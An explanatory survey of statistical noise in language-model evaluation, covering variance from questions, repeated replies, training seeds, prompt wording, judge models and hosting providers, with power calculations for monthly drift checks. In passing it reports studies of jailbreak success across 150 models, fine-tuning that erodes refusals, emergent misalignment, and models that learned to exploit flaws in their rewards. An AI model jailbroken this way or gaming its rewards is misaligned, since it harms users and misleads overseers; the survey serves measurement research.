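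Most problems gave the same result every time. With the detailed prompt, a model on average passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80 percent of the problems. The share of variance between problems (the intraclass correlation) was 0.74 for the median model. It ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. (These pooled figures leave out two models with inconsistent settings.)

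An analyst who treats a model's 495 attempts as independent gets an interval that is wrong for both possible targets. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6 percent of its attempts, and its 95 percent intervals had these widths:

| Method | Width in points |
|---|---|
| Treat all 495 attempts as independent | 8.6 |
| Population score (all problems of this kind) | 18.2 |
| Suite score (these 99 problems) | 4.1 |

For the median model, the first interval was 2.05 times too narrow for the population score and 1.96 times too wide for the suite score. In simulations based on three of the models, it contained the population score only 60 to 72 percent of the time and the suite score almost always.

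With correct intervals, the analysis could not statistically separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking, even though it compared models on the same problems. The three pairs it could separate differed by about 7 points or more, and the other 12 differed by at most 5.5. A list of 99 problems can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but can't rank similar ones.

More attempts would have helped very little. Unlimited repetition would have divided the variance of the median model's score by only 1.34, which narrows its interval by 14 percent. The largest factor was 1.71, for Gemini 3 Flash, whose interval would narrow by 23 percent. The factor changed little between the two prompts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* recommends two or three runs to estimate the variance components, then using the remaining runs on new problems. However, two runs give only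 a rough estimate. When the researchers estimated the factor from two runs on half the problems, the estimate differed from the value for the other half by about 0.26 on average, which is a large error when the median factor is only 0.34 above 1.

Scores vary more by chance on other tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, models that use tools over many steps, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperatures ten times. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Standard deviations were often about 1.5 points, so two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by three points or more about one time in six.

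Safety behaviour varies too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often models refused a prompt under some sampling seeds and complied under others, using five seeds per prompt. At temperature 1, this happened for 12 to 24 percent of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, it still happened for 5 to 12 percent, partly because the judge's verdicts were sometimes inconsistent.

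These results can be put on one scale, the share of questions on which five attempts all have the same outcome:

| Test | Same outcome five times |
|---|---|
| LeetCode problems, average of 16 models, mostly at temperature 0.3 | 80% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 at temperature 0.2 | 73% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1 | 63% |
| Refusals at temperature 1 | 76–88% |

The agent figures are calculated from the rates at which five attempts all succeed or all fail. In the refusal figures, five refusals in a row don't show that the model will always refuse that prompt. If a model complies with a prompt 10 percent of the time, all five replies will still be refusals 59 percent of the time.

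### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang compares prediction noise (from repeated replies) with data noise (from the choice of questions) using a method called *all-pairs comparison*. It takes every pair of models with published results on the same test and subtracts their scores question by question. If there are several replies per question, it then estimates how much each kind of noise contributes to the difference. Wang applied the method to more than 100,000 pairs.

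Two patterns appeared on most tests. First, when two models each give one reply per question and both have an accuracy of about p on N questions, the total standard error of their paired difference is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), the same as for one model's score alone. Second, prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging several replies per question can make a test much more sensitive.

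Wang illustrates this with models that pass about half of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. The table shows how large a difference must be to be significant at the 5 percent level.

| Comparison | One reply per problem | Many replies averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired on the same problems | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes most of the data noise but leaves the prediction noise, which averaging removes. The total noise falls substantially only when the tester does both.

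The gain is larger for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model). For the difference between their scores, the standard error from data noise was about one-sixth of the standard error from prediction noise. Averaging 36 replies per task would make the two equal and reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size. Wang instead averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints, and the difference between the runs went from 1.7 standard errors, which isn't significant, to 3.5.

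Data noise is small in such pairs, so analysts easily overestimate it if they don't subtract the random variation that remains in each question's average. On a test of 500 mathematics problems with five replies each, estimates without this correction were off by about 70 percent, and resampling up to 2,000 problems didn't help.

### Why repetition helps one comparison and not the other

Most of the variance between questions cancels in a paired difference but stays in a single score. Let b be that variance, w the reply variance, and r the correlation between the two models' long-run success rates across questions. With K replies per question from each model, and similar b and w for both, the two error variances are

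one score: (b + w/K)/N

paired difference: 2 × (b(1 − r) + w/K)/N

The maximum gain from repetition is therefore 1 + w/(b(1 − r)) for a paired difference, compared with 1 + w/b for a single score. The table shows this maximum for several assumed correlations, using the components estimated for GPT-4.1 on the LeetCode problems (b = 0.188, w = 0.055).

| Comparison | Most that repetition can divide the variance by | Largest cut in the standard error |
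|---|---|---|
| One score | 1.3 | 12% |
| Difference, r = 0.5 | 1.6 | 20% |
| Difference, r = 0.9 | 3.9 | 49% |
| Difference, r = 0.99 | 30 | 82% |

The same numbers can therefore support both conclusions. In Wang's theoretical model for the rule of thumb, two similar AI models have identical success rates on every question, and these rates follow a particular beta distribution. Exactly half of the variance of one model's replies then lies between questions, so repetition can at most halve the variance of a single score. The difference between the two models' scores has no data noise, so repetition can reduce its error without limit.

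Temperature also explains some of the disagreement. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that most of the noise in paired comparisons was prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, though the total was about the same at both. The LeetCode experiment used 0.3, near the low end, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* warns against applying its results to the higher temperatures common elsewhere. Wang's data also come only from tests with correct answers, so the balance could be different for refusals or honesty.

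Drift detection is a paired comparison, usually between closely related models. If the model hasn't changed, every question has a true difference of zero, and r is 1. The differences measured within one session are then all prediction noise. With the reply variance of 0.0874 assumed for the company's pilot, 360 replies a month give a standard error of 2.2 points for the change, and 1,800 replies a month reduce it to 1.0. Differences between sessions add to this error.

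Data noise matters again when a change affects only some questions. In the earlier example, where three of the 30 questions lose 50 points each, the fall in the population score has a standard error of 3.5 points with twelve replies per question. Unlimited replies would reduce this only to 2.7 points, so the company has to add questions to learn how widespread the change is.

The company would still need to repeat each question to find out which ones changed. To detect a fall from 85 to 35 percent on a single question with 80 percent power, while correcting for 30 such tests, it would need about 23 replies per question each month; with 12, it would miss many such falls.

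### When the new version is a new training run

The repeats so far all concern models that someone has already trained. When the company wants to know whether new training *data* or a new training *method* caused a change, it needs repeated training runs instead. Ignoring interactions with questions, the variance of the difference between two methods, each with T runs and n replies per run, is

2 × (σ²(run)/T + σ²(reply)/(Tn))

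Increasing n reduces only the second term. *Why2Speak* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The researchers trained models three times with each of two reward rules and measured a "dependence gap" as part of a test for faithful reasoning.

| Reward rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
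| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Each of the six effects was statistically significant within its own run. But someone who had trained only the second accuracy model would have confidently reported the opposite effect from someone who had trained only the first or third. The within-run test correctly ruled out chance variation in the replies, but it could not measure how much the effect varies by chance from one training run to another.

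In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured training noise in pretraining, the first stage of training. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only their random starting values, and tested them on 13 benchmarks. They concluded that the spread between training seeds was generally well below the 95 percent confidence interval for one model.

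That comparison sets a standard deviation against a margin of 1.96 standard errors. Dividing the margin by 1.96 makes the two comparable:

| Benchmark | Standard deviation between training seeds | Standard error from the number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.57 | 0.37 |

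In 5 of the 14 rows of results (MMLU appears in two formats), training noise was larger than the confidence interval based on one model's answers. That interval is therefore not a safe upper limit for training noise.

Wang looked at pairs of training seeds and found the same contrast. On Natural Questions, the pairs differed significantly more often than chance would produce, and on HellaSwag less often. A training seed changes the weights used to answer every question, so its effects can add up across the test, whereas a sampling seed affects each reply independently. This is why Wang's efficient estimate of prediction noise from question-level results doesn't work for training noise, which has to be measured by training more models.

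### Repeated fine-tuning

Researchers rarely repeat fine-tuning, even though it costs far less than pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models that used three seeds, says few studies compare repeated runs because doing so is expensive.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes how a Greek company spent weeks comparing training data and methods for models that reason in Greek, and built five more datasets to improve the results, before repeating a training configuration with different seeds. When it trained one configuration three times, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method the company had been interpreting.

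The low score came partly from logic problems, on which the second model scored 36 percent and the others about 55. The second model also left out the requested answer line on 41 percent of items, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the other two. Yet all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek. A company would therefore need many training runs to compare the accuracy of two methods, but perhaps only a few to find out which language the models reason in.

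Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90 percent power would take about 11 runs per method. An effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both figures are very uncertain because the standard deviation is estimated from only three runs. The 11 could be anything from 3 to about 400. That range also assumes a normal distribution, but the three scores look more like two ordinary runs and one failure.

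Training noise isn't always this large. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs for each of three ways to select test cases for programming problems. The standard deviation of the pass rate between seeds was about half a point or less for models with 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. The researchers were interested in differences in how the programs failed, which were much larger than the differences between seeds.

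Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues studied safety behaviour in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then sent each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another.

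Some of that gap is noise in the replies, which the researchers generated at temperature 0.7. If every reply were an independent draw, the scores of five identical models would typically span about 4.6 points on 440 requests. A nine-point span would be unusual, though this was the widest of many comparisons. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations, so the main conclusion didn't depend on the seed. Conclusions about smaller effects did vary with the seed. With a single Llama model, for example, the researchers might have reached the wrong conclusion about whether a higher temperature increases harm.

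Fraser and colleagues also tested the same models five times without retraining. The fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals, so a spread measured on one version may not apply to the next.

*Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. It is a harder case because the behaviour may or may not appear. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each, and took three replies to each of 240 prompts. They found a significant effect with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three more.

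A significant result with one seed and not the other doesn't by itself show that the seeds differ. On a scale from 0 to 10, Llama-3.1-70B became 0.99 points worse with the first seed and 2.06 points worse with the second, and only the second result was significant. Both may be imprecise measurements of a similar effect. However, the second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. If neither seed tended to give larger effects, the same seed would still give the larger effect in all five models one time in 16. One possible reason for the pattern is that each seed put the training examples in the same order for every model. The study would then contain only two example orders, however many models it tested.

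### Which jailbreaks work, across 150 models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide the most complete separation of training noise in safety behaviour. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each of these 75 models the same safety training with two seeds, producing 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. Each model gave 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests wrapped in text designed to get past a model's refusals.

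For every pair of models, they correlated the rates at which individual prompts got past refusal, correcting for sampling noise. They also checked how often an attack template that beat a second template by 10 to 20 points on one model did worse than the second template on the other model.

| What two models share | Correlation across prompts | Lead reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 2% |
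| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 25% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 27% |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as pretraining on different data. The best template stayed the best in 67 percent of pairs that shared a pretraining run and in 27 percent of pairs that shared only the data. Reusing the seed didn't reduce this variation much either. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, its correlation with the original was only 0.844.

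These correlations are the r in the formula for a paired difference. If the variance between prompts stays the same, changing the pretraining run leaves about 12 times as much question-specific variation in the difference as changing the safety-training seed. A company that repeats only the last stage of training can expect the new model to respond similarly to its old questions, and can gain a lot from collecting several replies to each one. After a new pretraining run, it needs more questions, and a jailbreak list compiled on the old model may miss the new model's weak points.

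The *average* failure rate follows a different pattern. Pretraining data accounted for 49 percent of its variance between models, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the safety-training seed for 19 percent. These shares are rough because they come from 25 datasets, and the interval for the pretraining data's share runs from 12 to 70 percent.

A single model estimated its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the differences between datasets. Comparing two datasets using one model each put them in the wrong order 23 percent of the time, judged against the average of all six models per dataset. Each model had produced about 64,000 replies, so collecting more would barely have reduced the error. Using three pretraining runs reduced it to 1.99 points. With this much variation between runs, detecting a five-point difference between two datasets with 80 percent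 power would take about eight pretraining runs on each.

The measured failure rates are doubtful because the judge model missed many refusals. Checking its results against human labels lowered the average failure rate from 53 percent to 28 percent. The main contrast doesn't depend only on the judge, since the researchers' own labels for four of the models also showed closer agreement within a pretraining run. It is not known whether the contrast holds for large commercial models. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of about 15,000 processor hours for one pretraining run at 7 billion parameters, so few organisations could repeat the experiment at that size.

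### The smallest useful number of training runs

When runs are this expensive, researchers often have only a handful, which may be too few for any result to be statistically significant. The appendix of *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) shows how to analyse such data. The study measured misalignment in models that had learned to exploit flaws in their rewards, with four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition. Its main error bars treated evaluation samples as the unit, which can understate the variation between runs. The appendix therefore reduces each run to one score and applies a *permutation test*, which counts how many ways of dividing the runs into two groups would separate the scores at least as strongly as the real division does.

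Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If all five scores in one condition exceed all five in the other, only that division and the same division with the conditions swapped are as extreme, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. Two of the study's comparisons reached this minimum. With four runs per condition, the minimum is 0.03. With three, the number in several of the fine-tuning studies, there are only 20 divisions, and even perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.10. A t-test can produce a smaller p-value from three runs, but it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, and one failed run like the one Kirouane and Petrocheilos found makes that assumption doubtful.

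## Experiments that vary questions, wording and judges together

Repeated runs measure one source of variation at a time. A crossed experiment varies several at once, for example by having every judge score every reply under every wording of the instructions, so the same data can be used to estimate how much variance each source contributes. Five recent studies have done this, and their estimates differ widely. Wording accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance in one experiment and about half in another.

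Messing ran two of these experiments. In one, three language-model judges marked 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, as safe or unsafe. In the other, three models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which needed no judge. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on exam questions that had been paraphrased or altered with typos, padding or extra context. In *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, Żatuchin (2026) collected 12,933 replies about 20 brands from Central and Eastern Europe and used a classifier to score how favourable each one was. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The fifth study is Boustanifar and Mansouri's, on earnings calls.

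| Experiment | Levels | Score | Variance of | Share due to wording | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, AILuminate | 141 replies, 3 judges, 5 wordings, 8 repeats | Safe or unsafe | The mean | Under 0.5% | Judges 43.8%, replies 20.8%, reply × judge 16.7%, wording × judge 12.4% |
| Messing, MMLU | 200 questions, 3 models, 4 wordings, 3 temperatures, 8 repeats | Right or wrong | The mean | 2.7%, with interactions | Questions 79.9%, question × model 10.5%, models 6.7% |
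| Romanou and colleagues | 6 benchmarks, 8 models, 4 groups of input changes, 1 reply | Right or wrong | One answer | About 50% for most open models, over 25% for commercial ones | Questions: the rest |
| Żatuchin, repeated prompts only | 20 brands, 8 languages, 3 models, 3 prompts, 5 replies | Sentiment from −1 to 1 | One reply | 0.3% | Sampling seed 34.8%, language 32.0%, interactions 29.6%, models 1.7%, brands 1.6% |
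| Hardy and Kim | 16 models, 7 rating tasks, several prompts | Squared gap between rating and learning gains | One rating | 2% | Tasks 8%, models 7%, mostly interactions and residual |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | 1,946 calls, 7 models | 13 graded measures | One score | Not varied | Calls 34.4%, models 33.4%, residual 32.2% |

### The same components give different shares

Some of the disagreement comes only from how the shares are calculated. The next table expresses the components from the company's pilot as shares of three different variances, for the suite with 30 questions, six paraphrases, two replies and one session a month.

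| Source | One reply | March population score | Change from March to April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 24% | 72% | 27% |
| Paraphrases | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Replies | 69% | 17% | 50% |
| Session | 0.1% | 7% | 21% |

Chance variation between replies is the main source of variance in a single reply. It accounts for a much smaller share of the variance in the March score, which averages 360 replies but only 30 questions. Its share rises again for the change between months, because most of the variance between questions cancels. A drift check needs the figures in the last column, which none of the five studies reports.

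Messing's figures are shares of the variance of a mean, which makes sources with few levels look large compared with sources averaged over many. In the AILuminate data, differences in the judges' average strictness account for 43.8 percent of that variance, and their disagreements over particular replies account for 16.7 percent. The mean averages those disagreements over 141 replies, so in a single verdict they contribute about 54 times as much variance as the differences in average strictness (141 × 16.7/43.8).

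The result also depends on whether paraphrases are nested (each question has its own) or crossed (all questions share the same templates). The company writes six separate paraphrases for each question, so the March score averages over 180 of them. If half of the paraphrase variance came instead from six templates shared by all the questions, that half would be averaged over only six values, and wording's share of the variance in the March score would rise from 4 to 39 percent. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) used nested paraphrases, which belonged to particular user intentions, with 25 replies to each. Its variance shares showed the same pattern with fewer replies, so 25 are probably unnecessary for estimating rough shares.

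The shares depend on which behaviour is scored, even within one dataset. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's data, the calls' share is below the average in the table when the models score integrity (13 percent) or how specific the answers are (4 percent).

### What counts as a paraphrase

Two of the experiments used MMLU and reached opposite conclusions about wording. Messing attributed 2.7 percent of the variance to wording, with accuracy between 83.9 and 85.3 percent under the four wordings. Romanou and colleagues found that changes to the input caused over half the variance. The two experiments calculated these shares from different variances and also counted different changes as harmless.

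Messing requires wordings to keep the same task, content and answer format. He therefore excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had kept it and marked those replies wrong, wording's share would have been 70 percent, which would have reversed the conclusion.

Romanou and colleagues accept any change that leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. A judge model found only five violations in 2,400 examples of the four riskiest kinds of change. But the rule allows much more than rewording. The default typo setting gives each word a 50 percent chance of being altered, and the padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end. These changes caused most of the loss in accuracy. Each figure in the table below is the accuracy lost, in points,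 from the worst change of that kind, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes such as typos | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Except for GPT-5, paraphrases cost these models less than a point. A share of about half is therefore a poor guide for a company whose six paraphrases are all clean English. It is more relevant to a product whose users type carelessly. (Another language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the questions easier by standardising their language, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge.)

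They also call their wording component an upper bound, because they took only one reply per version of each question and so can't separate the effect of wording from that of the sampling seed. The overestimate could be large. In the company's pilot, taking one reply per paraphrase would make wording appear to cause 76 percent of the variance of a reply, when it really causes 8 percent. The overestimate should be smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran at temperature zero.

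In an extreme case from finance, *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) reports that the choice of prompt accounted for 87 percent of the variance in GPT's economic scenarios and 40 percent in Llama's. But the prompts specified how severe the scenario should be, so a large share mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. The shares also exaggerate the difference between the models. Llama's scenarios for the same severity varied four to seven times as much as GPT's, which lowers the prompt's share even if its effect is the same. In percentage points, the prompt's effect was 4.35 for GPT and 2.59 for Llama.

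### Difficult questions and lopsided scores

When answers are scored pass or fail, scores on a question vary most if the model passes about half the time. The share of a benchmark's variance that comes from each source therefore depends on how many such questions it contains. In Romanou and colleagues' data, changes to the input caused over half the variance on MMLU and GPQA, but on TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC they caused less than differences between questions did.

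Their explanation is that many models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA, so only sensitivity to the input still distinguishes them. That seems doubtful for GPQA, which was written to be hard and on which small models do poorly. A model that is guessing may choose a different option after any change to the text, which the analysis would count as sensitivity to wording.

Graded scores can also be lopsided. In Żatuchin's data, 91.9 percent of replies have a sentiment of exactly zero, so the variance comes mostly from the other 8 percent. Messing's judges called 94 percent of the replies safe and disagreed mainly over borderline refusals. In either study, a different selection of brands or replies could change the shares considerably.

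### What three judges can establish

In the AILuminate experiment, judges are the largest source of error in the safety score. The three terms that involve judges make up 73 percent of the variance of the mean, and 68 to 83 percent when Messing leaves out any one judge. His published shares imply that using three judges instead of one would cut the standard error by roughly 40 percent, and using three wordings instead of one would cut it by roughly 20 percent. In his decision study, doing both cuts it by 49 percent.

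With three judges, the estimate of how much judges differ in average strictness has only two degrees of freedom. Messing treats the panel as fixed and divides the sum of the judges' squared offsets by three. If the judges are a sample from a larger population, the analyst has to divide by two, which raises the judges' share of the variance from 44 to 54 percent. Assuming a normal distribution, the true variance between judges could then be anywhere from 0.27 to 40 times the estimate, which puts their share between 24 and 98 percent if the other terms are held constant.

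Even at the low end, the three terms that involve judges would add up to 63 percent, which reasonably supports the claim that judges matter more than wording here. The 43.8 percent figure is of little use for predicting the results of another panel. Leaving out one judge at a time doesn't help much, because the remaining two judges provide only one degree of freedom.

Hardy and Kim's intervals show the same difficulty. Their 16 models account for 7 percent of the variance, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 18 percent. Their seven rating tasks account for 8 percent, but the interval runs from 1 to 62. The prompts have a median share of 2 percent and an interval from 0 to 58, so the choice of prompt could explain more than half of the variance. Hardy and Kim take the long upper tail as a sign that prompts are brittle, but it could also be there because they tested only a few prompts.

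With only a few judges, confidence intervals can also be too narrow to generalise to other judges. On Chatbot Arena, Messing's 95 percent intervals contained their target, the average over the same three judges and five wordings, at least 95 percent of the time. Generalising to other judges requires a multiplier of up to 4.30 instead of 1.96. If differences in judges' strictness were the only source of error, intervals from Messing's formula with three judges would contain the average across the population of judges about 75 percent of the time.

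### When a judge's bias cancels

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that more calls to the same judge can't remove its bias from a single score. In a monthly comparison, however, an unchanged judge's general strictness cancels out, as does any extra strictness on a question that appears in both months. Most of the judge variance in the AILuminate experiment would therefore not affect a drift check that keeps the same judge.

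If the provider updates the judge in April, the company can still keep the change in strictness out of the comparison as long as it has stored the March replies, even if the March version of its own model is no longer available. It mixes the replies from both months in random order and has the updated judge score them all. Comparing the new scores of the March replies with the old ones shows how much the judge has changed.

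A judge with constant *error rates* causes a different problem. Suppose it wrongly accepts 30 percent of unacceptable replies and wrongly rejects 5 percent of acceptable ones. If the model's true rate of acceptable replies is p, the measured rate is

0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.65p

When the true rate is 85 percent, the judge reports 85.25 percent, which is almost correct. When the true rate falls to 80 percent, it reports 82 percent, so a drop of 5 points appears as 3.25. Subtracting one reported rate from the other cancels the constant 0.30, but the factor 0.65 still shrinks the difference. To make up for this, the company would need about 2.4 times as many questions and replies, even without session noise. It can estimate the factor by having people label a sample of replies that includes enough unacceptable ones.

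The interaction between judge and tested model doesn't cancel either, because April's replies are new and the judge may score them with biases that didn't affect the earlier ones. Messing says his decomposition doesn't capture this interaction. Each item in his safety data is a single reply, so a judge's preference for a model's style is mixed into the term for replies and judges.

Suppose a judge's bias varies from one version to the next with a standard deviation of 2 points. The minimum detectable change in the opening suite would then rise from 8.7 to 11.8 points. With three judges whose biases vary independently, it would rise to 9.9 points.

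### Where to spend the next query

When the budget is large, Messing's planned allocation on MMLU has about half the error of asking each question once. It uses other wordings after all 200 questions have been asked. This improvement is possible only because the target is the score on those 200 questions. Questions accounted for 80 percent of the variance of the mean, so extra wordings could have done little to improve an estimate of the score on all questions of that kind.

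Żatuchin derives an allocation for measuring how AI models describe brands. It starts from 25 queries about each brand: one language, one model, five paraphrases and five repeats. Żatuchin then compares adding repeats, paraphrases, models or languages, in blocks that cost between 25 and 75 queries. Putting the published components into the same formula for an equal budget of 100 queries gives these error variances for ranking brands:

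| Design | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Starting design, 25 queries | 0.0062 |
| 20 repeats instead of 5 | 0.0057 |
| 20 paraphrases instead of 5, or 4 models instead of 1 | 0.0043 |
| 4 languages instead of 1 | 0.0015 |

Żatuchin recommends adding languages and models before adding a sixth repeat. The advice about repeats follows partly from the formula, because each new paraphrase, model or language also brings new draws of the sampling seed. If adding one requires no more resources than a repeat, it reduces the repeat noise just as much and may reduce other errors too.

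The finding that language accounts for more variance than the choice of model is much less secure. The language component corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10, which a gap of 0.30 between English and the other seven languages could by itself produce. Żatuchin reports that for 16 of the 20 brands, the scores in all seven differed from the English score by more than 0.15, with gaps of up to about 0.33. The component may therefore reflect a difference between English and the rest rather than differences among all eight languages. It may also reflect the classifier, since one model scored every reply and could treat English differently. *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin's earlier protocol, found the opposite order, with models accounting for 21.8 percent of the variance and language for 2.9 percent.

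The analysis in the paper's first version has no confidence intervals. It estimates the brand-by-model and brand-by-prompt interactions as zero from only three models and three prompts, which is why paraphrases and models are interchangeable in the table. The three models also differ because one searches the web and the other two don't. These estimates are too weak to use for deciding how many measurements another study needs.

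Language is also a fixed factor for many purposes, so a company that sells only in Poland gains little from including Latvian answers in its average. In a drift check, the languages worth adding are those the product's users speak.

### How many wordings are enough

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, try to answer this with a definition. A number of prompt variants is sufficient if the average score over that many random variants is unlikely to differ from the average over all variants by more than a chosen margin. They suggest a margin of one percentage point and a 10 percent chance of exceeding it. Their method has four steps:

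1. Choose the margin and the probability.
2. Define the possible variants, such as different instructions, orders of the answer options and separators.
3. Run one reference model on a large number of variants, 100 in their experiments, and find how small a random subset still gives nearly the same average.
4. Test all the models on that number of variants and report the distribution of scores as well as the average.

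If the scores under different variants have a standard deviation of s points and are roughly normal, the definition requires about (1.645 × s/1)² variants. That is 3 variants for a standard deviation of 1 point, 11 for 2 points, 25 for 3 points and 68 for 5 points, so no single number is right for every test. Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks and found that the number depended on both the model and the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many variants as Llama 3.3 70B, so a cheaper model may be good enough for planning how many variants to use.

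The method has two weaknesses when the spread is large or is itself of interest. It compares each subset with the pool of 100 variants that contains it, so the difference shrinks to zero as the subset approaches 100. With a standard deviation of 5 points, this lowers the apparent requirement from 68 variants to 41. The definition also requires the *variance* across variants to be estimated to within the same margin of 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 5 points is a variance of only 0.0025, so an estimate of zero would pass. A tester measuring a model's sensitivity to wording needs a stricter standard. Even with 30 variants, the estimated standard deviation could be about a third too low.

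An earlier method makes each wording cheaper to test. PromptEval, which Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024, gives each template only some of the questions and fits a model of the form

logit(success rate) = effect of the template − difficulty of the question

The statistical model estimates how difficult each question is from the replies under all the templates, so it can adjust a template's score upwards if that template happened to receive hard questions. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. Polo and colleagues reported that they could estimate the distribution of MMLU scores across 100 templates with as many replies as two ordinary runs of the benchmark would take.

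Lior and colleagues object that PromptEval works only for yes-or-no scores. Its basic formula also assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder by the same amount on the logit scale. Estimates of a template's average score may still be reasonably accurate if this assumption is slightly wrong, but the formula can't detect a template that causes failures on only a few questions.

For a monthly check, the company should apply either method to the *change* in score. It can run both versions under each template and calculate the difference. These differences may vary much less than the scores. If the standard deviation is 3 points for the scores but 1 point for the differences, 3 templates would be enough instead of 25.

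## Comparisons across deployment settings, providers and hardware

Changing how a model is run can change its scores, even if its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same.

### How far scores move when the weights stay the same

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests many developers' models, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that four common software packages for running GPQA-Diamond use different instructions and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different instructions and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent.

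The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a press account from January 2026, repeated this range but left out that the differences weren't statistically significant. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it kept the same implementation. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two single runs scoring near 77 percent has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or 3.0 points. The six-point gap is only twice that, and it is the widest of several. The result doesn't rule out a real effect, because such a comparison has 80 percent power only for differences of 8.4 points or more.

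Other changes moved scores much further. A *scaffold* is the software that runs a model as an agent, giving it instructions and tools.

| What changed | Test and model | Largest gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and temperature | GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss | 6 |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | 11 |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | 15 |
| Programming interface | tau-bench (customer-service tasks), MiniMax's model | 23 |
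| Provider | GPQA-Diamond, GLM-4.6 at 15 providers | about 40 |

The 23-point figure comes from MiniMax itself. The Decoder describes a chart for GLM-4.6, an open model that many companies host, in which some providers reach about 80 percent and others stay below 40 percent.

Much of the gap between providers is probably due to technical failures rather than worse answers. Epoch AI averaged four runs per provider and counted a request as wrong if it still failed after three retries. Some providers rejected requests because there were too many, returned empty replies, or cut replies off before the advertised limit. One provider never received the instruction on how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

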